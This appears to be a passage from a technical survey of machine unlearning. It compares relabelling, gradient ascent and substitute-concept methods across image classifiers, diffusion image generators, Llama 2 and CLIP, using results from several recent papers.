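Relabelling is applied to a list of pictures. If the list contains every picture labelled "automobile", removing the pictures is the same as removing the label. But the concept to be removed may not match any of the classifier's labels. A company may have to delete its pictures of babies from a classifier that labels them only as "people", or it may want to remove everything about people when it has only identified pictures of boys and girls.

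*Decoupling the Class Label and the Target Concept in Machine Unlearning* (Zhu, Han and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes between the labels of the reported pictures, the labels the model returns and the concept to be removed. It uses CIFAR-100 because the dataset's 100 classes are also grouped into 20 broader categories, and a model can learn either set of labels. The category "people" contains babies, boys, girls, men and women. In each of the paper's four cases, the owner has reported the pictures of boys and girls. The percentages are forget accuracies for the whole concept, including any pictures the owner did not report.

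| Case | Labels the model returns | Concept to remove | Retrained | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All matched | 100 classes, including "boy" and "girl" | Boys and girls | 0.00% | 1.00% |
| Target mismatch | 100 classes, including "boy" and "girl" | All people | 0.00% | 58.89% |
| Model mismatch | 20 categories, including "people" | Boys and girls | 88.22% | 80.11% |
| Data mismatch | 20 categories, including "people" | All people | 0.00% | 89.78% |

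Random labelling comes close to the retrained model when the class label and the concept match. It fails when the concept is all people and the model has separate labels for boys and girls, because the retain term trains the network to keep recognising babies, men and women. The owner never reported those three classes, so they stay in the retain set with their true labels. The model still recognises 58.89% of people on average across the five classes. If it recognises 1% of boys and girls, as in the matched case, it must recognise about 97.5% of babies, men and women.

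The same calculation for the model with broad categories gives about 96% for the unreported people. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning on random labels left forget accuracy at 51.25% in the target mismatch and 76.47% in the data mismatch, where it should have been zero. In the model mismatch, it reduced forget accuracy to 53.69%, compared with 87.76% for the retrained model.

The last two rows of the table show a problem that tuning can't solve. Random labelling starts from the same model and the same reported pictures in both, but the correct result is a model that still calls most boys and girls "people" in one case and never returns "people" in the other. Gradient ascent on the reported pictures has the same problem. It reduced forget accuracy to 6.00% when the concept was all people, which is nearly right, and to 6.78% when the concept was only boys and girls, which is far too low.

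Even the 80.11% in the model mismatch looks better than it is. A membership inference attack based on the model's confidence apparently classified 99.00% of the pictures of boys and girls as outside the training data, compared with 25.78% for the retrained model. The model still returned the right category for most of them, but probably with much less confidence than a model never trained on them.

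### Finding the pictures that nobody reported

Zhu and colleagues propose a method called TARget-aware Forgetting (TARF), which uses gradient ascent instead of changed labels:

1. Raise the loss on the reported pictures for a short time, and record how much the loss changes on all the others.
2. If the concept is broader than the reported pictures, leave the classes that changed the most out of the retain set. Train on the rest with true labels while continuing the ascent with decreasing strength.
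3. Stop the ascent and train only on the selected retain set.

The loss is

L(θ) = k(t) · mean over the reported pictures of [log p_y(x)] + mean over the other pictures of [−τ(x) · log p_y(x)]

The weight k(t) falls to zero during training, and τ(x) is 1 for pictures to keep and 0 for pictures to leave out. The first step relies on the network's features. If boys and men have similar features, raising the loss on boys will also raise it on men. In a 2026 conference presentation, Zhu and colleagues use this step when the concept is broader than the reported pictures. The second step is meant to separate boys and girls from the other people who share their label.

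When the task was to remove all people from the model with broad categories, TARF's forget accuracy was 0.00% and its test accuracy was 78.98%, compared with 80.15% after retraining. When the task was to remove only boys and girls, the attack classified 26.00% of them as outside the training data, almost the same as for the retrained model.

TARF still needs the owner to specify the concept. A large change in the loss on men is a reason to leave them out if the concept is people, but to protect them if it is boys and girls. For the target mismatch, Zhu and colleagues also assume that the owner knows how many unreported classes belong to the concept. The method can help find those classes, but the full scope of the request can't be determined from the reported pictures alone.

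### Forgetting babies but not people

Foster, Fogarty and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Approach to Machine Unlearning*, give more examples of a concept narrower than the label. They trained a vision transformer on the 20 broad categories of CIFAR-100 and removed one of the original classes at a time. The table shows how often each model assigned the removed pictures to the right category, averaged over ten runs. The paper calls the random-label method "Amnesiac" but describes it as relabelling followed by training on the retain set.

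| Removed class | Original | Retrained | Random labels | Fine-tuned on the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baby | 96.4% | 93.2% | 38.8% | 85.4% |
| Sea | 99.2% | 95.1% | 21.4% | 89.2% |
| Lamp | 89.6% | 34.5% | 0.6% | 16.9% |
| Mushroom | 97.0% | 26.6% | 0.2% | 15.7% |
| Rocket | 94.5% | 22.3% | 0.8% | 6.2% |

The retrained model was trained without any pictures of babies, but it classifies 93.2% of them as "people". It learned that label from pictures of boys, girls, men and women, who share many features with babies. The sea belongs to a category of landscapes with similar horizons and skies. The rocket's category also contains tanks, tractors, streetcars and lawn mowers, from which a model can learn little about what a rocket looks like. The right forget accuracy therefore depends on which classes remain in the category, and the model's owner can't know it in advance.

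Fine-tuning on random labels doesn't account for this difference. It lowers the "people" logit on pictures of babies, while the retain term raises it on pictures of other people. These opposing effects leave the model at 38.8%, more than 54 points below the retrained model. For the sea, the gap is almost 74 points.

Fine-tuning on the retain set alone follows the retrained model much more closely, with gaps of at most 18 points, because it sets no target for the removed pictures. However, it reduced accuracy on the other classes to about 87%, compared with about 93% for random labels and 95% for retraining, so neither fine-tuning method is satisfactory here.

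Membership inference gives another reason not to aim for zero. The attack classified 91.6% of the removed pictures of babies as training data with the original model, 77.4% with the retrained model and 0.9% with the model fine-tuned on random labels. With the retrained model, the attack is wrong about most babies, probably because that model is about as confident on them as on the people it trained on. Despite the 0.9% result, someone who tries a few photographs of babies on the random-label model would find that its output for them is quite different from its output for other people, which suggests that the owner removed them.

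Foster and colleagues state that the aim is to match the retrained model, since forgetting too much can also reveal what was forgotten, but they don't always apply this standard. Their own method, which smooths the network's output around each forgotten picture, reduced forget accuracy to zero for all five classes. They acknowledge that it over-forgets, but also count its lower accuracy on rockets than Boundary Shrink's as an advantage. The retrained model scored 22.3% on rockets and Boundary Shrink scored 48.4%, so the two methods missed by similar amounts in opposite directions. Rockets are the only one of these classes in the paper's main comparison, and they make the problem look small, since a score of zero on babies is 93 points below the retrained model's.

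Zero would be the right target if the owner wanted the classifier to deny that babies are people, but few products would need that. An owner who wants to keep pictures of babies out of a system would do better to give them a separate label and reject them. After a deletion request, the replacement label for a baby should usually be "people", because the remaining data support it, even though this may look like a failure to forget. The half-deleted couches in Dolgova and Stich's experiment raise the same difficulty within a single class.

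### A feature that no label names

Sometimes the concept to remove doesn't belong to a single class. Suppose most of the fish in a training set have a blue background, and the network has learned to use the blue as evidence for "fish". The blue is a shortcut, like the simple feature in the toy model of Dolgova and colleagues. In that model, retraining makes the network switch from the shortcut to a more complex feature (the product of two inputs), but training on random labels does not.

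The way the data are built explains why. Each example has a label y of +1 or −1 and three inputs. One input, the shortcut s, equals y times a constant c. The other two, z₁ and z₂, are each positive or negative at random, and only their product is informative about the label. The forget set is a fraction ε of the data.

| | Retain set | Forget set |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the data | 1 − ε | ε |
| Sign of the shortcut | Same as the label | Same as the label |
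| Sign of the product z₁z₂ | Same as the label | Opposite to the label |
| Size of the product | ε | 1 − ε |

Averaged over all the data, the evidence from the product cancels exactly:

(1 − ε) · ε − ε · (1 − ε) = 0

A network trained on all the data therefore learns only the shortcut. When a network is trained without the forget set, nothing cancels the product, and the part of the network that computes it grows much faster than the part that uses the shortcut. Unlearning here has to add a feature the original network never learned, as well as weaken the shortcut.

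To see what random labels do instead, let S be the strength of the shortcut in the network's score for the correct label, and P the strength of the product. The scores are then

retained example: S + εP
forgotten example: S − (1 − ε)P

Training on random labels pulls the score of the forgotten examples to zero, which happens when S = (1 − ε)P. A retained example then scores (1 − ε)P + εP = P, and the shortcut supplies a share 1 − ε of that score. If the forget set is 1% of the data, the shortcut still supplies 99% of the score on retained examples, whereas after retraining its share approaches zero. Training on the retain set as well makes both strengths grow, but in the same proportion.

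The fine-tuned network is then undecided about the forgotten examples, while the retrained network would confidently give them the wrong label. Changed labels specify an output for each forgotten example, and the network can produce that output and still use the feature that the deletion should have made unimportant.

The toy model proves that this can happen but gives little indication of how often, because its numbers are chosen so that the evidence cancels exactly. With ε at 1%, the product is 99 times as large in a forgotten example as in a retained one, which is how such a small group can keep the original network from learning a feature.

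### Experiments on real pictures

For real networks, Dolgova and colleagues define features as patterns of activity that recur when they train the same network 20 times. They then check whether each feature of the retrained networks has a counterpart in the unlearned ones:

discrepancy = √(sum of w_t² d_t²) / √(sum of w_t²), with d_t = √(1 − min(1, ρ_t/γ)²)

Here w_t is the strength of feature t, ρ_t is its highest correlation with any feature of the unlearned networks, and γ is the correlation that counts as a full match. The discrepancy is 0 if every feature has a full match and 1 if no feature has any counterpart.

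In the main experiment, the researchers removed 20 classes from a small vision transformer, one from each of CIFAR-100's 20 categories. These classes made up a fifth of the data. To test what the model's features were still useful for, they trained a linear probe on them to distinguish 102 kinds of flowers.

| Model | Forget accuracy | Discrepancy on flower pictures | Accuracy on flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
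| Original | not given | 0.049 | 89.71% |
| Retrained | 0.0% | 0.000 | 90.29% |
| SalUn | 0.9% | 0.134 | 80.40% |
| Fine-tuned on the retain set | 0.3% | 0.139 | 79.62% |
| Random labels | 0.4% | 0.160 | 75.46% |

All three unlearning methods in the table look successful by forget accuracy. Fine-tuning on random labels had the highest discrepancy of the eight methods tested and lost almost 15 points on flowers. Most of this loss probably comes from the extra training, since fine-tuning with true labels lost almost 11 points. The changed labels may account for the other four points, though the settings differed between methods. The network has lost useful features that retraining would have kept, which is a different failure from a forgotten class staying separable inside the network.

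To test whether the missing features cause the loss, Dolgova and colleagues took them from a retrained network and added them to networks unlearned with SalUn. This recovered most of the lost accuracy on flowers, while adding random features did not. The procedure helps to explain the damage, but it is not a practical repair because it requires a retrained network.

A second experiment, on 20 classes of sea animals, trees and flowers, is closer to the case of the fish and their blue backgrounds. Its forget set contains about 2,320 pictures, or 4.64% of the training data: sea animals with a mostly blue border and plants with a mostly green one. Every class keeps its other pictures, so no label disappears. Again, methods with similar accuracy had quite different features, and replacing SalUn's mismatched features moved its later behaviour closer to that of a retrained model.

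These results don't establish that random labels leave the colour shortcut in place, because the discrepancy covers all features together. A more direct test would be to change the border colour of new pictures and count how many predictions change in the original, unlearned and retrained networks.

Differences in features can matter later even if the outputs agree now. When an owner trains the last layer on one new picture i, the logits of another picture j change by

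−η · g_i · (h_i · h_j)

where η is the learning rate, g_i the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits of picture i, and h_i and h_j the two pictures' features. Suppose both pictures have blue backgrounds. If h_i · h_j is 0.9 in the unlearned network and 0.1 in the retrained one, the same update moves the second picture's logits nine times as far in the unlearned network. Two networks that gave identical answers before the update would then start to disagree, and the old shortcut could again affect predictions.

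## The same method in image generators and language models

A text-conditioned image generator takes a written prompt and returns a picture, the reverse of a classifier, so relabelling the forgotten pictures would teach it the wrong thing. If the owner paired pictures of garbage trucks with the prompt "church" and trained as usual, the generator would learn to draw garbage trucks when asked for churches. The owner instead has to change what the generator draws for the prompt "garbage truck".

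The generators in these experiments are diffusion models. During training, random noise ε partly obscures a picture, and the network learns to predict that noise from the noisy picture x_t and the prompt c. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes some of the predicted noise at each of many steps. The prompt affects the picture only through these predictions.

SalUn redirects a prompt by making its predictions match those for another prompt, c′:

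L(θ) = mean over the forget set of |ε_θ(x_t, c′) − ε_θ(x_t, c)|² + β · mean over the retain set of |ε − ε_θ(x_t, c)|²

In the first term, c is the forgotten prompt and c′ is the substitute, which corresponds to the replacement label. The second term, the retain term, is the ordinary training loss. As written, both predictions in the first term come from the network being trained, so the network could also lower the loss by making "church" produce garbage trucks. Only the retain term discourages this. Other methods avoid the problem by taking the substitute's prediction from a frozen copy of the original network.

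### SalUn on ten classes

Fan and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion, a widely used open generator, with Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognised ImageNet classes. They removed one class at a time, and an image classifier then checked whether pictures made from prompts such as "an image of [garbage truck]" still showed it. These are averages over the ten classes:

| Method | Pictures that still showed the class | FID for the other classes |
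|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 0.18% | 1.22 |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 0.60% | 1.49 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 57.46% | 1.30 |

So 99.82% of SalUn's pictures no longer showed the class. FID, the Fréchet inception distance, measures how much two sets of pictures differ. A standard image network turns each picture into a list of features, and the distance compares the averages μ and covariances Σ of the two sets:

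FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + trace(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Lower is better, and identical statistics give zero.

Both columns can make a method look better than it is. The classifier may fail to recognise a class because the generator never drew it well. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025) tested the original Stable Diffusion and found that the classifier's first choice was "cassette player" for only 5.4% of the model's pictures of cassette players. This probably explains why Forget-Me-Not scores 93.8% for forgetting cassette players but only 15.4% for golf balls. FID pools all the other classes, so it can hide damage to one of them.

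Fan and colleagues also used a smaller diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, which was small enough to retrain. After they removed airplanes, the FID was 11.21 with SalUn and 11.69 with the retrained model. Random labelling without the saliency mask damaged the pictures of other classes, such as cars and birds, and so did gradient ascent. Fine-tuning on the retain set failed to remove the airplanes.

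A random mask also gave noisy or distorted pictures, so Fan and colleagues consider the choice of weights essential for generators. In classifiers, Habbati and colleagues found that the class could be recovered from the features about equally well with the saliency mask, a random mask or no mask. These results are compatible because one concerns picture quality and the other concerns what the features encode. But the evidence for generators is a few sample pictures, with no FID for the random mask or for plain random labelling. FID rose when SalUn changed far more than half of the weights, which shows that the number of weights changed matters but doesn't show that the saliency mask picks the right ones.

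### What the forgotten prompt then produces

SalUn's algorithm assigns the substitutes once, before training. When a whole class is being forgotten, the only stated condition is that the substitute differs from that class. For nudity, the substitute is fixed, and the model has to produce for "a photo of a nude person" what it produces for "a photo of a person wearing clothes". Fan and colleagues generated 800 pictures from each prompt, with the first prompt's pictures as the forget set and the second's as the retain set.

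A fixed substitute makes the result easy to predict. *PECKER* (Ma, Deng and colleagues, 2026) calls the substitute a "cover class" and replaces class 0 with class 1, so one wrong class dominates by design. The airplane class comes to produce automobiles in CIFAR-10 and birds in STL-10, a similar dataset with a different class order. The paper uses more sensible substitutes for celebrities, replacing Brad Pitt with "a middle-aged man" and Angelina Jolie with "a middle-aged woman".

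Using several random substitutes causes a problem in image generators that it doesn't cause in classifiers. Squared error is lowest when the prediction is the average of the targets, so if one substitute calls for a noise value of 0.2 at some pixel and another for 0.8, the best single prediction is 0.5. A classifier can validly express uncertainty by averaging several labels, but averaging the predictions for a church and a golf ball may not lead to a good picture of anything. Giving each picture a fixed substitute helps little in the early steps of generation, when the noisy pictures are nearly indistinguishable. Averaging could contribute to the poor pictures that random labelling produced, though none of these experiments compares random with fixed substitutes.

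### Substitutes and damage to related concepts

Bui and colleagues measured how the choice of substitute affects other concepts. They chose 25 ImageNet concepts in five groups, such as dogs and vehicles, erased one at a time, and generated 500 pictures of each concept. With an empty prompt as the substitute, erasing "English springer" also made the generator much worse at drawing closely related breeds, while most vehicles and instruments hardly changed. The exceptions were "bell cote" and "oboe", which the original model already drew poorly and which got worse no matter which concept the researchers erased.

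They then kept the erased concept fixed and varied the substitute:

- A synonym did the least damage but also erased the least.
- A close relative, such as "Clumber spaniel" for "English springer", protected the other concepts best while still erasing the target.
- A general term, such as "dog", still harmed related concepts.
- Unrelated concepts did about as much damage as the empty prompt.

Their own method, Adaptive Guided Erasure, searches during training for a substitute whose pictures differ from those of the forgotten concept, which rules out synonyms. The substitute should also be the concept that the update would harm most, which points to a close relative. The loss then protects that concept as well. The next table shows how often the classifier's first choice was the right class after each method had erased five Imagenette classes at once. Unified Concept Editing calculates the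 new weights directly instead of training.

| Method | Erased classes | Other five classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 4.5% | 41.2% |
| Unified Concept Editing | 0.0% | 23.4% |
| Adaptive Guided Erasure | 1.9% | 73.6% |

In the test by Fan and colleagues, Erased Stable Diffusion had an FID of 1.49, which suggested that it did almost no damage. Erasing five classes is harder than erasing one, but the difference in results is also a reason to check whether the generator can still draw each remaining class.

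Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SELECT*, reached a similar conclusion by varying only the type of substitute for ten targets, including cats, ambulances and Mickey Mouse. Substitutes that overlapped with the target suppressed it least. Distant ones suppressed it more strongly but did the most damage to other concepts. The best compromise was a "sibling" from the same category that lacks the target's defining features.

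Their method has a language model propose siblings. It discards those that evoke the same associated words as the target, then picks the one that reads most naturally in the original prompts. The best of the remaining siblings go on a list of concepts to protect. These are averages over nine erased objects:

| Substitute | Target still recognised | Synonyms still recognised | Related concepts recognised | Unrelated concepts recognised |
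|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 45.9% | 49.5% | 91.4% | 94.6% |
| Fixed general word, such as "sky" | 35.6% | 44.1% | 91.6% | 94.6% |
| Sibling, with protected list | 0.5% | 7.6% | 92.5% | 97.0% |

The last row combines a better substitute with a protected list, so we can't tell from the table how much each contributes. Siblings also get harder to find as the number of targets grows, because the sibling of one celebrity may be another celebrity the owner wants to erase.

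*Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025), however, found that substitutes did not consistently protect related concepts. Adding the related concepts to the retain set reduced the damage but made the erased concept more likely to come back. The siblings in *SELECT* may avoid this because they lack the target's defining features, but the two studies also differ in methods and concepts.

Even with a good substitute, a model may still produce the concept from prompts that evoke it without naming it. *Erasing with Precision* (2025) gives the example of a generator that no longer responds to "Van Gogh style" but still produced a picture in that style from the prompt "A painting of starry night". Zhang and colleagues note that after "blood" is removed, prompts with words such as "wound" and "stain" can still produce bloodstains.

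### Random answers in language models

Language models predict text, so the nearest equivalent of a wrong label is a wrong answer to a question. Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024), in *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, tried to remove skills this way. They used the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 and 21 multiple-choice tasks on subjects such as science, everyday physics, grammar and whether one sentence follows from another. Each question had one correct answer and one wrong one.

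They first fine-tuned the model on the correct answers, using up to 1,000 questions per task. They then trained it on the same questions, but in each epoch they picked one of the two options at random as the target, so the average target was 50:50. They used no retain set. Training ran for up to 100 epochs but stopped early if test accuracy fell below 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing.

The model learned to give near-random answers to the training questions. On new questions from the same task, the results varied enormously:

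| Task | Accuracy after training on 1,000 questions | Accuracy after training on 100 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy (school science) | 86% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 50% | 66% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 69% | 71% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a text) | 50% | 77% |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 50% | 57% |
| MultiNLI (the same, with more varied texts) | 79% | 61% |
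| WNLI (the same, with ambiguous pronouns) | 97% | 97% |

Zhang, Choshen and Andreas conclude that commonsense tasks resist forgetting, while tasks about grammar and whether one sentence follows from another are easier to forget. MultiNLI and WNLI, which belong to the second group, are exceptions. They also consider the level of forgetting similar with 100 and with 1,000 questions. The averages over the 19 tasks with published figures are close, at 69% and 65%, but the levels for some individual tasks, such as BoolQ, are not.

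A model trained on random answers to science questions still answered new science questions correctly, but began guessing at whether one sentence follows from another. On many tasks, the model lost more accuracy after training on random answers to a different task than after training on random answers to the same task. How much it forgot depended mainly on which task it was tested on, rather than which it was trained on.

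The difficulty of a task did not predict how well the model forgot it. Forgetting spread somewhat better on tasks where the model had been less confident and where its internal features varied less between questions. The results were similar when the researchers always trained on the wrong answer and when they used two older models, GPT-J and GPT-2.

A possible explanation is that each question has its own pair of answers, so there is no single "automobile" logit to lower. The model can either memorise the training questions or change how it generally chooses between options. Memorising leaves the rest of the task intact, but a general change affects every task, probably starting with those on which the model was least confident. Without a retain set, nothing in the training penalises such a change.

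Linear probes could still distinguish correct from incorrect answers about as well after forgetting as before, even on tasks where the model had started answering at random. As in classifiers, training on random targets had changed the output far more than it changed the information inside the network.

Later work tests how easily the lost performance comes back, mostly with other unlearning methods. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), further training restored it, but quantization, which stores the weights with less precision, did not. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) attributes the easy recovery to existing methods mostly altering the directions in which the model's internal features vary most, because further training quickly reverses those changes. It proposes altering the directions with less variation instead, where changes are harder to reverse.

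### Mismatched captions in CLIP

CLIP matches pictures with text. One network turns a picture into a vector, another does the same for a caption, and training brings the vectors of matching pairs together. An owner can make CLIP forget a pair by training it to match the picture with a different caption, which serves as the wrong label.

Han, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning the Noisy Correspondence Makes CLIP More Robust*, argue that random or handwritten captions give "ambiguous" directions for forgetting. A CIFAR-10 picture has only nine wrong labels, but there is no limit to the number of wrong captions, and each moves the picture's vector in a different direction. The model may then forget the pair by learning another meaningless one, which distorts the arrangement of the other vectors. Han and colleagues instead learn an opposite for each caption, far from the original but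 still compatible with unrelated pictures. They aim to remove pairs that never matched, so their argument may apply less to forgetting a well-defined class.

Removing a class can harm a model's other abilities even without wrong captions. In *Targeted Forgetting of Image Subgroups in CLIP Models* (2025), Zhang, Liu and colleagues lower the similarity between the forgotten pictures and their label. They report that forgetting "airplane" this way can also harm the recognition of other classes, so they train the model further on retained pictures and then average the new weights with the original ones.

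### What carries over from classifiers

The advice to choose a close relative carries over best, although the reasons differ. "Truck" is a good replacement label for an automobile because a retrained classifier would assign it. "Clumber spaniel" is a good substitute for "English springer" because it does the least damage to other concepts. Nobody knows whether a retrained Stable Diffusion would generate a Clumber spaniel, since retraining it costs too much. Retraining smaller models doesn't fully solve this problem. For generators retrained on CIFAR-10 without airplanes, Fan and colleagues report an FID of 11.69, while Ma and colleagues report 303.34. The second figure suggests that the retrained model barely produced usable pictures, so it can't serve as a standard.

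Forget accuracy is also less informative for image generators and language models than for classifiers. An owner can test a classifier on new pictures of automobiles and count how many it still labels correctly. But a generator or language model accepts any text as a prompt, so one that scores zero on the tested prompts may still produce the removed content when the request is worded differently.

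In image generators, the damage mostly stays close to the forgotten concept, as expected. In the language-model experiment, however, fine-tuning on random answers to science questions harmed a different skill and left science mostly intact. Anyone using this method on a language model therefore has to test unrelated tasks as well as similar ones.
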